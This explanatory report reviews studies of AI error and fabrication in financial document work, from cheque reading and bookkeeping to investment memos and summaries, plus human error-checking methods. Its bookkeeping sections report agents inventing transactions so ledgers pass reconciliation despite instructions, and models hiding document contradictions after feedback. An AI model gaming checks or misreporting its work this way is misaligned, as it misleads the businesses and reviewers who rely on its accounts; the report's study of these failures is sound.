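The researchers gave GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, neither of which is a current model, images of 243 cheques from a public collection. The collection's records listed two different amounts for 124 of the cheques and left one amount blank for the other 119. The researchers counted each blank as zero, so two equal amounts were always a wrong answer under their scoring. They presented the cheques in ten ways and measured how often each model returned equal amounts. The table shows six of these ways.

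| How the researchers presented the cheque | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cheque, nothing hidden | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Numerals read from a close crop, words from the whole cheque | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Words blacked out when the model had to read the words | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| Coloured boxes drawn around both amounts | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Numbered grid laid over the cheque | 39.1% | 24.3% |
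| Numerals blacked out when the model had to read the numerals | 73.7% | 49.0% |

In the bottom row, the model was asked for a number it could not see and should have said so. Instead, GPT-4.1 gave the same amount for both fields on nearly three quarters of the cheques. The blank records don't explain this, since the rates were 71.0% and 52.4% on the 124 cheques with two recorded amounts. When nothing was hidden, the models still returned equal amounts for 9.7% and 4.0% of those 124 cheques, and for 4% to 6% of 598 mismatched cheques from two Indian collections. Software that only compares the two extracted amounts would have passed all of these matching pairs.

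Choi and colleagues suggest that a black box shows the model that an amount exists and leaves the rest of the cheque to infer it from. With a close crop of the numerals, which leaves nothing to infer from, agreement almost disappeared. The researchers do not claim, however, that the models copied one amount to the other. The black box might affect a model in other ways, cropping changes the size of the image, and they ran each cheque only once per set-up. It is also unclear why hiding the words had so little effect. But ordinary misreading would not make two different amounts come out equal so much more often when the numerals are hidden.

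A second measure shows how far the answer for the numerals moved towards the amount in words. If *C* is the true amount in numerals, *L* the true amount in words and *Ĉ* the model's answer for the numerals, the drift is

(*Ĉ* − *C*) / (*L* − *C*).

For a cheque with 17 in numerals and 20 in words, drift is 0 if the answer is 17, 0.67 if it is 19 and 1 if it is 20. With the whole cheque visible, the average drift was close to zero. In another test, the researchers hid each amount in turn and asked for the hidden one. The two answers agreed on only 19.8% of cheques for GPT-4.1 and 13.6% for Claude, but where they disagreed, the median drift was 1 for both models. The typical answer for the hidden numerals matched the amount in words, while the answer for the hidden words was a different figure. This analysis was exploratory, and drift measures how close an answer is to the amount in words,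 not whether the model copied it. If the models did take the figure from the words, the rates of agreement understate how often they did so.

As a remedy, the researchers also tried showing the model a screenshot of a table of worked examples before each cheque. The best of their three tables had ten examples, half with matching amounts and half without.

| | GPT-4.1 before | GPT-4.1 after | Claude before | Claude after |
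|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both amounts correct | 64.6% | 73.7% | 41.2% | 52.7% |
| Two amounts equal | 2.9% | 9.5% | 7.0% | 0.4% |

Both models became more accurate, but GPT-4.1 also returned equal amounts about three times as often. A bank that used the remedy with GPT-4.1 would get more cheques right, but its comparison rule would miss more of the remaining errors. On the 124 cheques with two recorded amounts, Claude's gain in accuracy shrank to 8.1 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. Choi and colleagues used one fixed set of examples for each table and varied their number and content together, so they can't say what caused the changes. They also did not try the remedy on the two Indian collections. Even with the remedy, GPT-4.1 got at least one amount wrong on about a quarter of the cheques and Claude on almost half.

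The paper suggests that invoices, forms and medical records could have the same problem, since they also contain related fields, but it includes no tests of them.

### One invented entry that balances the books

When a model reads a cheque, it has one other number to go by. In bookkeeping, an agent often has an exact target, because the ledger has to match the closing balance on the bank statement (accountants call this check a reconciliation). If some transactions are missing, the agent can calculate the difference and enter that amount.

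In the hypothetical example below, the agent can read the opening and closing balances for March but only the first three of six transactions.

| Item | Bank statement | Agent's ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | $5,000.00 | $5,000.00 |
| Customer payment | +$2,400.00 | +$2,400.00 |
| Rent | −$1,150.00 | −$1,150.00 |
| Supplier | −$386.40 | −$386.40 |
| Insurance | −$212.75 | |
| Electricity bill, paid a second time by mistake | −$95.00 | |
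| Refund from a shop | +$40.00 | |
| "Office supplies, 28 March" | | −$267.75 |
| Closing balance | $5,595.85 | $5,595.85 |

The transactions that the agent could read give a balance of $5,863.60. The missing amount *x* is therefore

*x* = 5,595.85 − 5,863.60 = −267.75.

A purchase of office supplies for $267.75 makes the ledger agree to the cent. Some amount will always do this, however many transactions are missing and whatever they were for, so the agreement is no evidence that the purchase took place. The firm still has no record of its insurance payment and no reason to ask the electricity company to refund the $95. April then begins with the correct opening balance, so that month's reconciliation will not reveal the problem either.

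Human bookkeepers also sometimes enter an invented figure, called a plug, to make accounts balance. If the plug is labelled "unexplained difference", the next person knows to investigate it. The agent's entry has a date and a description, so nobody has a reason to check it.

Penrose, a New York company that sells accounting software, reported invented transactions of this kind in AccountingBench, a test it published in July 2025. The models had to close the books each month for a year for a real software company with revenue in the millions, and Penrose compared the results with a certified accountant's books. According to Public Accountant, the strongest models were usually within 1% of the accountant's balances after the first month. By the end, balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Models had recorded transactions before they had correctly interpreted the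 source data, and they had trouble correcting these mistakes later, so each month's errors carried over into the next.

The models had to pass reconciliation checks, and they did so even as the books got worse. According to Penrose's explanation, quoted in a discussion of the test on the technology forum Hacker News, some of the transactions that made the numbers add up were false, and others were real but unrelated. Penrose had explicitly told the models not to do this. One commenter also quotes the list of tools, which let the models write and run Python programs, so they had a reliable way to do the arithmetic.

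AccountingBench tested models that are now more than a year old on one company's books, and Penrose has a commercial interest in how reliable general-purpose models appear. The results are good evidence that agents can invent entries to pass a check, but they don't establish how often current agents do it. Penrose does not appear to have published a rerun with 2026 models.

An informal trial inspired by the test went better. Moriarity (2026), in *Claude is my accountant now*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a year of bank and payment records from a small software business with about $20,000 in revenue. The agent produced a set of accounts in under six minutes and asked about a $300 payment it could not identify. Moriarity then confirmed that the two account balances, $2,638.11 and $90.59, added up to the $2,728.70 in the report. Nothing suggests that the agent invented anything, but this check would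 not have caught it if it had. The office supplies in the March example would have passed it too.

### When agreement becomes the goal

Models don't always produce figures that agree with each other. Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *FinBalance*, gave six models bundles of synthetic invoices, statements and contracts, and asked for journal entries and a final balance sheet. They then computed a second balance sheet from each model's entries. DeepSeek Chat's reported balance sheet was right in 6.7% of cases, while the one computed from its entries was right in 47.3%. Four of the six models had a gap of at least 26 percentage points between the two accuracy rates. In a long calculation, a model's mistakes may well show up as totals that don't match.

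That warning can disappear if the system sends the mismatch back to the model. Tumpati and colleagues compared the reported balance sheet with the model's entries. They then gave the model the difference for each section, such as current assets being $2,800 too low, and one chance to revise its answer. For three models, the share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points.

The same test included 23 bundles in which the documents contradicted each other. The models should have reported the contradiction and left the balance sheet empty. After the feedback, the share of these contradictions that Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified fell by 52 percentage points, or about 12 of the 23. The share fell by 17 points for Qwen 3 235B and by 13 for Gemini 3 Flash, though the drop for Gemini could be chance. The researchers think the feedback pushed the models to reconcile documents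 that they should have flagged. The samples are small, but the experiment is relevant to the explanation for AccountingBench because it compares the same models with and without a message that their figures disagree. Such messages help when the documents are sound and the model has made an arithmetic error, but they can lead the model to hide contradictions when the documents themselves are wrong.

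Two records can agree and both be wrong even when an agent has changed neither. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the month-end accounts of fictional companies. One task concerned costs that a law firm had paid on behalf of its clients. Muse Spark 1.1 found that the list of these costs and the matching account both had a balance of $0.00, and reported that the two reconciled. But the firm had recorded $23,500 in fees for contract lawyers as ordinary expenses, so the fees were missing from both the list and the account where they belonged. The agent had not opened the document that would have shown how to treat the fees, and it took the zero balance as a sign that no adjustment was needed.

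This was an omission, not a fabrication, but the accounts looked just as sound. It also seems typical of how the best models now fail at such work. Benchek and colleagues examined 74 failures by the three leading models and found that none came from misusing a tool. The models often found the right documents and calculated the right intermediate figures, then used the wrong source or basis for the next step. The researchers had chosen tasks that earlier models did badly on, so the test shows what goes wrong better than it shows how often.

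### Which features of the output are no help

A feature of the output helps a reader to spot invented values only if invented and copied values differ in how often they have it. In terms of odds,

odds after seeing the feature = odds before × P(feature | invented) / P(feature | copied).

Suppose one value in 100 is invented. If every value in the table has two decimal places, checking the format of a value leaves the chance that it was invented at one in 100. The reader therefore can't tell from correct formatting where a value came from, particularly when a template forced every value into that format. Incorrect formatting is still worth noticing because it shows that something went wrong.

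Precision isn't reliable evidence that a figure is real either. People tend to take an exact figure as a sign that someone measured it or looked it up, since a person who is guessing usually gives a round number. But a model can write $267.75 as easily as $270, and in the March example the cents came from a subtraction.

Software can check whether a total matches its line items, and a mismatch reveals an error. A match is some evidence that the figures were read correctly, because a misread digit usually breaks the sum. But it doesn't help rule out invented values if the agent could see the total it had to match or made up all the figures together, because the agent can then choose an entry that makes the sum correct.

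Agents can also easily produce a fluent explanation. In the law firm task, the agent's final answer listed three other comparisons that had passed, with amounts to the cent, and corrected a small labelling error of $2,950. It reads like a careful accountant's work, but it omits the $23,500. In the cheque study, GPT-4.1's confidence ratings were no more useful. It rated its confidence in reading the numerals at 95 out of 100 on average when it wrongly gave the same figure for both amounts, compared with 84 across all cheques.

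The name of a source document is more useful because someone can open the document and check, but the name alone proves little. Tumpati and colleagues found that 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's journal entries with the correct accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions about citations lowered that share by only 1.4 percentage points.

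## How do error rates vary with the task and the input?

Published error rates for document work range from about 1% to 100%. Some of the spread reflects differences in difficulty, since reading a total off a clean invoice is easier than building a balance sheet from a folder of contracts and bank statements. But much of it comes from what the researchers counted. The same set of outputs can have an error rate below 2% or around 40%, depending on the measure.

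### What the published rates count

In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), Luo, Gong and colleagues had four AI agents write 1,440 memos about 30 listed companies over 12 quarters, using only filings and other official company documents. The researchers split the memos into 77,272 claims and used a program to compare each claim with the same documents. A claim counted as refuted only if the documents directly contradicted it.

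| Agent | Claims refuted | Memos with at least one refuted claim | Expected share of memos if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 1.77% | 36.9% | 68% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28% | 40.6% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.17% | 40.3% | 43% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 1.19% | 41.1% | 47% |

The last column, which is not from the paper, applies the formula from the invoice example, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to each agent's average number of claims per memo. Those averages ranged from 48 to 63.

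Codex had the highest error rate per claim but the lowest per memo. Its errors came in clusters, with an average of three refuted claims in each memo that had any, compared with about one and a half for the other agents. One type of mistake explains much of this. In 132 of its 402 refuted claims, Codex reported that a company had not disclosed a figure that was in the documents. It made this mistake about comparable sales growth in three sections of a memo on Home Depot, although the earnings release gave the figure as 0.8%. Without the 132 false reports of missing data, Codex's error rate per claim would have been 1.19%, the same as Qwen's.

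The refuted claims are only some of the errors. The program left 5% to 11% of claims undecided, and an invented statement about something the filings never mention would probably be among them. Luo and colleagues give the example of claims about events after the quarter ended, which no sentence in the documents contradicts. Human reviewers agreed with the program on 94% of a sample of 200 refuted claims. The preprint still has blank placeholders for the results of a similar check on claims the program marked as correct, so the number of errors the program missed is unknown.

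Other studies count errors by answer, field or whole balance sheet, and they define an error in different ways. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) counts every field in a record as wrong if a misplaced comma stops a program from reading the record. Most studies also combine misreadings, omissions and inventions in a single figure. Only one of the benchmarks below measures fabrication separately. It uses questions that have no answer in the documents, and its rates are shares of those questions alone, so a rate of 25% does not mean that a quarter of all values are invented.

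### Looking up and calculating values

That benchmark comes from Roig (2026), *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* Roig works for the vendor Kamiwaza AI, but the paper describes its method in detail. Templates generate the documents from a database of fictional entities and facts, without a language model, so every question has a known answer and an ordinary program can grade the responses. Some questions concern a single document, and others require the model to combine several. The trap questions concern entities that appear nowhere, or an optional field that a particular document lacks.

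Roig tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, around the end of 2025. With documents totalling 32,000 tokens, very roughly 24,000 English words, the best model, GLM 4.5, invented an answer to 1.19% of the trap questions. Only seven models were below 10%. The median was about 25%, and the worst model invented an answer 78% of the time. Roig reports each model at the settings that gave it the lowest rate.

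Models that answered questions accurately did not necessarily fabricate less. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air both answered about 90% of the single-document questions correctly, but Llama invented answers to 49.5% of the trap questions and GLM to 3.4%. A company that tested the two models only on values in its documents would see almost no difference between them.

Larger models did not consistently fabricate less either. The Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters fabricated in 40.0% of cases and the one with 405 billion in 26.5%, but the one with 70 billion fabricated more often than both. Roig suggests that resistance to fabrication depends mainly on how developers train a model. This fits the explanation based on training and grading, though Roig did not examine how the models were trained.

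Temperature is a setting that controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. The usual advice for factual work is to set it to 0, so that the software always picks the most probable token. Roig compared 0 with three higher settings in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. A temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of them and the lowest fabrication rate in 47%. These results support the usual advice more than they undermine it, because each of the four settings would come out best in only about a quarter of cases if temperature made no difference. Roig concludes, however, that a temperature of 0 can increase fabrication for most models. Temperature mattered far less than the choice of model.

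A clearer drawback of setting the temperature to 0 is that some models repeat themselves endlessly when the input is long. With 200,000 tokens of input, GLM 4.7 did this in 2.59% of answers at temperature 0 and in 0.05% at temperature 1. This wastes time, but the user can see it happening.

Small differences between models in this test mean little, because the same model's rate changed when it ran on a different machine. One model fabricated in 24.0% of cases on one server and 21.6% on another of the same type. DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated in 6.4% of cases on one type of hardware and 14.4% on another, a gap that Roig attributes to different versions of the software that ran the model.

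In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested models on calculations as well as simple look-ups. They took sentences from the annual reports of 453 large American companies, hid a number in each and asked 16 models to restore it from the report's tables. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the accuracy rates below are mainly of historical interest.

| How to find the hidden number | Numbers tested | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
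|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a single cell | 1,606 | 97.0% | 91.8% | 91.1% | 34.7% |
| Compare one measure across periods or categories | 635 | 82.6% | 94.0% | 90.4% | 40.9% |
| Combine two measures | 135 | 94.1% | 96.3% | 77.8% | 53.3% |
| Combine three or more, or calculate in several steps | 10 | 80.0% | 90.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that errors increase as the calculation becomes more complex. The table only partly supports this. Gemini did better at combining two measures than at reading one cell, and a single number in the bottom row changes the accuracy by ten percentage points. Accuracy declined more steadily in a smaller set of 300 numbers that financial experts had sorted by hand. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93.9% on single cells to 87.9%, 72.7% and finally 37.5%, but the last figure is based on eight numbers.

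Many errors were in the unit or scale, not the digits. For example, a model might write "$150" for $150 million. Correcting this kind of mistake alone would have raised Llama's accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%.

In one harder example, a property fund acquired a 90% interest in a venture that bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. The models had to work out what the fund paid for its share. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of the price and answered $55.9 million. The right answer was $20.2 million, because a mortgage had covered most of the purchase. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out the size of the mortgage from a table elsewhere in the report, subtracted it from the price and took 90% of the remainder. A reviewer who checked only the multiplication would have missed the error.

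Zhang and colleagues kept only numbers that GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had all labelled as possible to work out. This probably removed some of the hardest cases. It also means the benchmark did not test whether a model would report that a number was missing. Roig found the largest differences between models that read equally well on that kind of test.

### Filling in forms and records

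Ferguson and colleagues at the vendor Contextual AI gave 35 PDF documents to six models: GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each document came with a template that listed the fields to fill in. They counted an output as valid if a program could read it and it followed the template. They have published their data and scoring program.

| Document | Fields in the template | Average pages | Average length of the correct output, in tokens | Valid outputs | Fields correct |
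|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports results | 12 | 3 | 3,400 | 90% | 12.5% |
| Credit agreements | 13 | 137 | 900 | 67% | 56.3% |
| Research papers | 16 | 42 | 25,400 | 39% | 20.8% |
| CVs | 31 | 3 | 3,200 | 62% | 18.4% |
| Annual and quarterly company filings | 369 | 60 | 24,400 | 0% | 0% |

No model produced a valid record for any of the company filings, but this does not show that the models invented values. In 19 of the 42 attempts, the model returned nothing. In another 20, it left a comma after the last item in a list, which strict programs reject. A company would notice either failure immediately, and a small repair program could remove the commas. Ferguson and colleagues nevertheless counted all 369 fields as wrong in every attempt. The filings account for 84% of the fields in the test, so they lower the overall share of correct fields to 4.6%.

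The figures for credit agreements are also misleading. The Claude models could not accept PDFs of more than 100 pages, so all 20 of their attempts failed before the models read anything. The other four models produced a valid record every time and got 84% of the fields right.

Undetected errors are more likely in the valid records, since nothing stops these records from entering a database. Models got 72.9% of the fields in them right. But the scoring treats a whole list as one field, so one athlete's record in the wrong position could make the entire list fail even if most of the values were correct. This explains how sports results could have so many valid outputs and so few correct fields. The scoring program can distinguish a missing value from an invented one, but the main results combine them, so the 27.1% failure rate is not a fabrication rate.

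Ferguson and colleagues also tried the setting that forces a model's output to fit the template, which should have prevented the stray commas. With this setting, the share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, partly because every provider's system rejected the template for CVs as unsupported. GPT-5's accuracy on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%. Forcing the format may work well for short templates, but it created new failures for complicated ones.

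Invoices have far fewer fields, and models do better on them. Berghaus, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing*, tested eight models on 500 clean synthetic invoices, 350 scanned invoices and 1,000 scanned receipts. They gave each model either an image of the page or text that a separate program, Docling, had extracted from it. The table gives the share of fields that two of the models, both now more than a year old, got right.

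| Documents | Gemini 2.5 Pro, image | Gemini 2.5 Pro, extracted text | GPT-5 Chat, image | GPT-5 Chat, extracted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean invoices | 96.5% | 85.1% | 96.0% | 84.9% |
| Scanned invoices | 92.7% | 63.9% | 88.0% | 64.0% |
| Scanned receipts | 87.5% | 46.5% | 69.2% | 42.4% |

The models scored higher in every row when they read the image directly than when they read extracted text. On the clean invoices, all eight models scored between 84% and 86% with extracted text. This suggests that the extraction program made most of the errors, and a better model cannot restore digits lost at that step.

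The hardest field on the clean invoices was the IBAN (international bank account number). Models often confused the digit 0 with the letters O and U. Berghaus and colleagues required an exact match, so a single wrong character made the whole answer count as an error. This is stricter than the scoring in some other benchmarks, but it suits a bank account number.

Berghaus and colleagues acknowledge that the models may also have been trained on the public datasets. They would not have been trained on a company's private invoices, so their accuracy on those may be somewhat lower than these rates.

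### Combining and condensing documents

Bookkeeping requires a model to decide which documents belong together and what they mean for the accounts. In the test by Tumpati and colleagues, the best of six models got 46% of balance sheets exactly right, counting only the 480 bundles whose documents were consistent. The bundles came as clean text, so poor scans cannot explain the errors. Each bundle also included plausible but irrelevant documents. Adding more of them made the results worse, but the task remained hard when the researchers controlled for the amount of text.

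An error of more than a cent anywhere made the whole balance sheet count as wrong, so the 46% figure doesn't mean that most individual amounts were wrong. For illustration, a model that got each of 15 amounts right 95% of the time, independently, would produce a perfect sheet only 46% of the time, since 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46. Zhang's high accuracy rates and Tumpati's low ones could therefore describe models of similar ability.

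In longer written reports, an agent can also put a real figure in the wrong place. An investment professional compared some of the memos in Luo's study with their sources. In some, the agent had swapped two neighbouring rows of a table of forecasts. In others, it had treated operating cash flow and free cash flow as the same, although free cash flow normally subtracts spending on equipment and buildings. A reviewer who searched the filing for the number would find it, but would have to read the label as well to notice the mistake.

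Summaries can mislead even when every figure is right. An agent often condenses a long document before another model uses it. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects investment decisions, using 300 sections of quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. GPT-5.4-mini reduced each text to a short list of points, about 4% of its original length.

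Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then judged whether each company's prospects were bad, neutral or good. They read the full text three times and the summary three times. The researchers averaged the probabilities from the three readings of each, and counted a decision as changed if the most likely label differed between the two.

Models sometimes reach different decisions when they read the same text twice, so Lee and colleagues also measured how often the decision changed when the models reread the full document.

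| What the models read the second time | Quarterly filings: decisions changed | Earnings calls: decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| An ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary written to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The better supported of two such summaries, chosen by an agent | 19.5% | 19.9% |

Ordinary summaries changed the decision more than four times as often as rereading did. They tended to keep the headline results and drop context such as caveats and comparisons, which made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers added the missing context to summaries that had changed the decision, the original decision returned in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of random or routine facts. Missing context therefore explains part of the effect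 but probably not all of it.

Asking for caveats clearly helped with the filings but helped less with the calls. The agent in the last row checked two summaries against the source wherever the summaries disagreed, but its advantage over the simpler request was not statistically significant. These results are changes in a model's decision, not errors against a known right answer, and Lee and colleagues did not test human investors. But they show a limit to checking figures one by one, since a reviewer could confirm every number in a summary and not notice that it left out a warning.

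### The rates side by side

The table converts the results to error rates where possible. The rows use different units, so a lower number does not necessarily mean an easier task.

| Task | Input | Unit counted | Models and date | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions that have no answer (Roig) | Synthetic documents, 32,000 tokens | Trap questions with an invented answer | 35 open-weight models, late 2025 | 1.2% for the best, about 25% for the median |
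| Restoring numbers from tables (Zhang and colleagues) | American annual reports | Wrong numbers or units | 16 models, mid-2025 or earlier; historical | 4.4% for the best |
| Filling a 13-field template (Ferguson and colleagues) | Credit agreements, 137 pages on average | Wrong, missing or invented fields | GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models, late 2025 | 13% to 19% |
| Filling a 369-field template (Ferguson and colleagues) | Company filings, 60 pages on average | Records that a program can't read or that break the template | Six models, late 2025 | 100% |
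| Extracting invoice fields (Berghaus and colleagues) | Images of clean and scanned invoices | Fields without an exact match | Eight models, 2025; historical | 3.5% clean and 7.3% scanned for the best |
| Building a balance sheet (Tumpati and colleagues) | Bundles of synthetic business documents | Balance sheets with any error | Six models, published 2026 | 54% for the best |
| Writing investment memos (Luo and colleagues) | Filings and other company documents | Claims that the documents contradict | Four agents, June and August 2026 | 1.2% to 1.8% |
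| The same memos | The same documents | Memos with at least one such claim | The same agents | 37% to 41% |
| Summarising for another model (Lee and colleagues) | Quarterly filings and earnings calls | Changed investment decisions | GPT-5.4-mini as summariser, published 2026 | 25% to 31%, against 6% to 7% on rereading |

Newer models have probably improved on several of these figures, particularly the 2025 invoice results. But more than a third of the memos contained a contradicted claim, even though the agents that wrote them were recent in the summer of 2026.

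### Which features of the input matter

The best accuracy in Berghaus's study fell from 96.5% on clean invoices to 92.7% on scanned invoices and 87.5% on scanned receipts. The decline can't be attributed to scan quality alone, because the three sets differed in their documents and in the fields to be extracted, and the clean invoices were synthetic while the scanned ones were real. To isolate the effect of scan quality, researchers would have to print, blur or crease the same invoices and test them again.

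Results were much worse with extracted text than with images. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap was 11 percentage points on clean invoices and 41 on receipts. The text extraction program may have misread characters or lost the layout that shows which label belongs to which number, but the study doesn't separate these causes. In Ferguson's test, complicated structure alone did not prevent valid output. The sports results had the most deeply nested template, with records inside other records, but also the highest share of valid outputs.

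The advice to use images does not always hold for small models, which a firm may want to run on its own computers when its documents are sensitive. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest open-weight model that Berghaus and colleagues tested, got 45.7% of fields right from images of clean invoices and 84.6% from extracted text. On scanned invoices, even this model did better with images, getting 76.0% of fields right against 55.4% from text.

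**Handwriting and language.** The scanned invoices included stamps and handwritten notes, but Berghaus and colleagues did not report separate results for pages that had them. Roig used only English documents and warns that fabrication rates may differ in other languages. The rates in the table are therefore weak evidence for how often agents fabricate data from a handwritten medical note or a contract in Polish. A company with many such documents would need to run its own test.

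Roig tested 11 models at three input lengths. The table shows how often four of them invented an answer to a trap question, at the best settings for each length. It also includes the median for all 11, calculated from the published figures.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.2% | 16.9% | 27.5% |
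| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Median of the 11 models | 23.3% | 22.1% | 41.0% |

The paper describes fabrication as rising steeply with length and nearly tripling at 128,000 tokens, but the tripling refers to the best model at each length. The median fabrication rate among the 11 models hardly changed between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, then almost doubled at 200,000. A test on short documents can mislead. GLM 4.6, for example, was among the best models at the shortest length and the worst at the longest, although it officially supported all three lengths.

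Ferguson and colleagues got the best results on the longest documents, the credit agreements. This is compatible with Roig's finding because the credit agreements required only 13 fields and very little output, and most of the requested values were in the text, whereas Roig's trap questions measured what models did when an answer was missing. A possible explanation for Roig's finding, which Roig did not test, is that a longer input gives a model more similar names and numbers to confuse with the missing one.

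Ferguson and colleagues name the number of fields in a template as the main predictor of failure, but their results point more towards the length of the output. Research papers needed only three more fields than credit agreements, but their lists of more than 100 references made the correct output about 28 times as long, and models produced valid records for them in 39% of attempts. Company filings had both the most fields and a very long output, so it is unclear which of the two caused their failures. Splitting a large template into several smaller requests might help, but the study did not test this.

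**Absent values.** How many values an agent invents depends on the model and on how often documents lack the requested value. If *a* is the share of fields that are absent and *f* is the share of absent fields for which the agent invents a value, the invented share of all fields is *a* × *f*.

The earlier hypothetical batch had 1,000 invoices with 40 fields each. Suppose 5% of those fields are absent, for example because some suppliers do not print a purchase-order number. That makes 2,000 absent values. At Roig's median rate of 25%, the agent would invent 500 of them, or 1.25% of all fields. At the best model's rate of 1.19%, it would invent about 24. These figures are not predictions, because Roig combined questions about missing fields with questions about entities that did not exist, and a model may respond differently to an empty box in a template.

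A company can change *a* without changing the model. If it asks for a purchase-order number only on invoices from suppliers that use them, the agent has fewer blanks to fill. A general template that includes every possible field for every supplier gives the agent more blanks to fill.

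## How well do people find these errors?

In experiments, people who check figures by eye miss many errors. They do much better when the method makes them read every value from the source. A person who compares an invented total with the invoice should notice it, because the invoice shows a different number or none. The experiments below used typed data, spreadsheets and search images, not the output of AI agents, so they are better evidence of how checking fails than of how many fabricated fields a reviewer would catch.

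### Comparing typed data with paper

Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011), in *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, gave 38 students 20 paper data sheets with 34 values on each. An Excel file held the same 680 values, except for errors the researchers had planted. The students had to find and correct the errors using one of three methods. In visual checking, they compared the screen with the paper. In reading aloud, a researcher read out the paper values while the student followed on the screen. In double entry, the student typed all the values again, and the computer highlighted every cell where the two versions differed.

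| Method | Students | Errors left, on average | Share of the 680 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double entry | 19 | 0.47 | 0.07% |
| Reading aloud | 7 | 1.14 | 0.17% |
| Visual checking | 12 | 12.42 | 1.8% |

Visual checking left about 26 times as many errors as double entry. These counts include any correct values that students mistakenly changed. Only seven students checked by reading aloud, too few to establish that it was better than visual checking.

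A larger study, *Preventing human error* (Barchard and Pace, 2011), had 195 students type in 30 data sheets themselves. Students who then checked their entries by eye left about 31 times as many errors as those who used double entry. The visual checkers did not do significantly better than students who typed the data once and never checked it. Because of the errors they left, two thirds of the visual checkers got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a common measure of how well a test's questions agree with each other. Some values were wrong by more than 0.40 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

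People may be especially bad at finding their own typing errors. *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (Barchard, Freeman and colleagues, 2019) avoided that problem by testing 412 students on planted errors. Double entry was again clearly the most accurate method. Reading aloud with a partner did worse than the small 2011 study had suggested, and students who read the values aloud to themselves were often substantially more accurate. When double entry is impractical, the researchers now recommend either reading aloud alone or visual checking, which they had previously dismissed.

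Double entry catches so many errors because two people, or one person on two occasions, seldom make the same mistake in the same place. Take the hypothetical batch of 40,000 fields, of which the agent got 1% wrong. Suppose a clerk types every field again without seeing the agent's values and also gets 1% wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in

0.01 × 0.01 × 40,000 = 4

fields, and the comparison misses these only if both wrong values are identical. It also highlights about 800 mismatches, roughly half of which are the clerk's own mistakes. The independence assumption fails if a smudged 8 looks like a 3 to both of them.

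Double entry is particularly good at catching fabrication. The clerk has to find a total on the page before typing it in, so if the scan is unreadable, the clerk discovers that there is nothing to copy. Someone checking by eye starts with a plausible number on the screen and may convince themselves that the smudge matches it. But double entry repeats most of the work that the agent was supposed to save.

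Double entry can also fail after the computer has found a mismatch. Whenever students in the 2019 study left an error behind, they had made the two versions match, sometimes by adding a new error. Barchard and colleagues suggest giving the mismatches to a different person, who would be more likely to check the paper originals. The same could happen with an agent's output. A clerk who can barely read a total might type $832, see that the agent has $882, and change their own entry to match without looking at the invoice again.

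### Inspecting spreadsheets

If the agent has built a forecast or a balance sheet, the reviewer must work out what each cell should contain, because there may be no single value on a page to compare it with. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviews nine experiments in which more than 1,000 people in total inspected spreadsheets for errors. On average, they found 60% of them. People are typically 95% to 99% accurate when they write a formula or enter a cell, so they are much better at avoiding errors than at finding them.

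Most of these experiments used planted errors, which may be easier or harder to find than errors that people make naturally. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) therefore used 44 spreadsheets that business students had built from a written description of a company, which contained 97 natural errors. Other students each inspected one spreadsheet, knowing only that it might contain errors, and together they found 54 of the 97, or 56%. They found 69% of the errors in which the builder had the right plan but carried it out badly, for example by typing the wrong number, and 48% of those in which the plan itself was wrong. When the plan is wrong, the cell often looks normal, much like the two matching balances of zero that the agent produced in the law firm task.

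Aurigemma and Panko also describe an experiment by Warren Anderson. Its 65 participants, who had used spreadsheets for almost seven years on average, found 37% of 15 planted errors, and the detection rate differed greatly between types of error.

| Planted error | Share of people who found it |
|---|---|
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% |
| "25" typed instead of the cell reference C25 | 55% |
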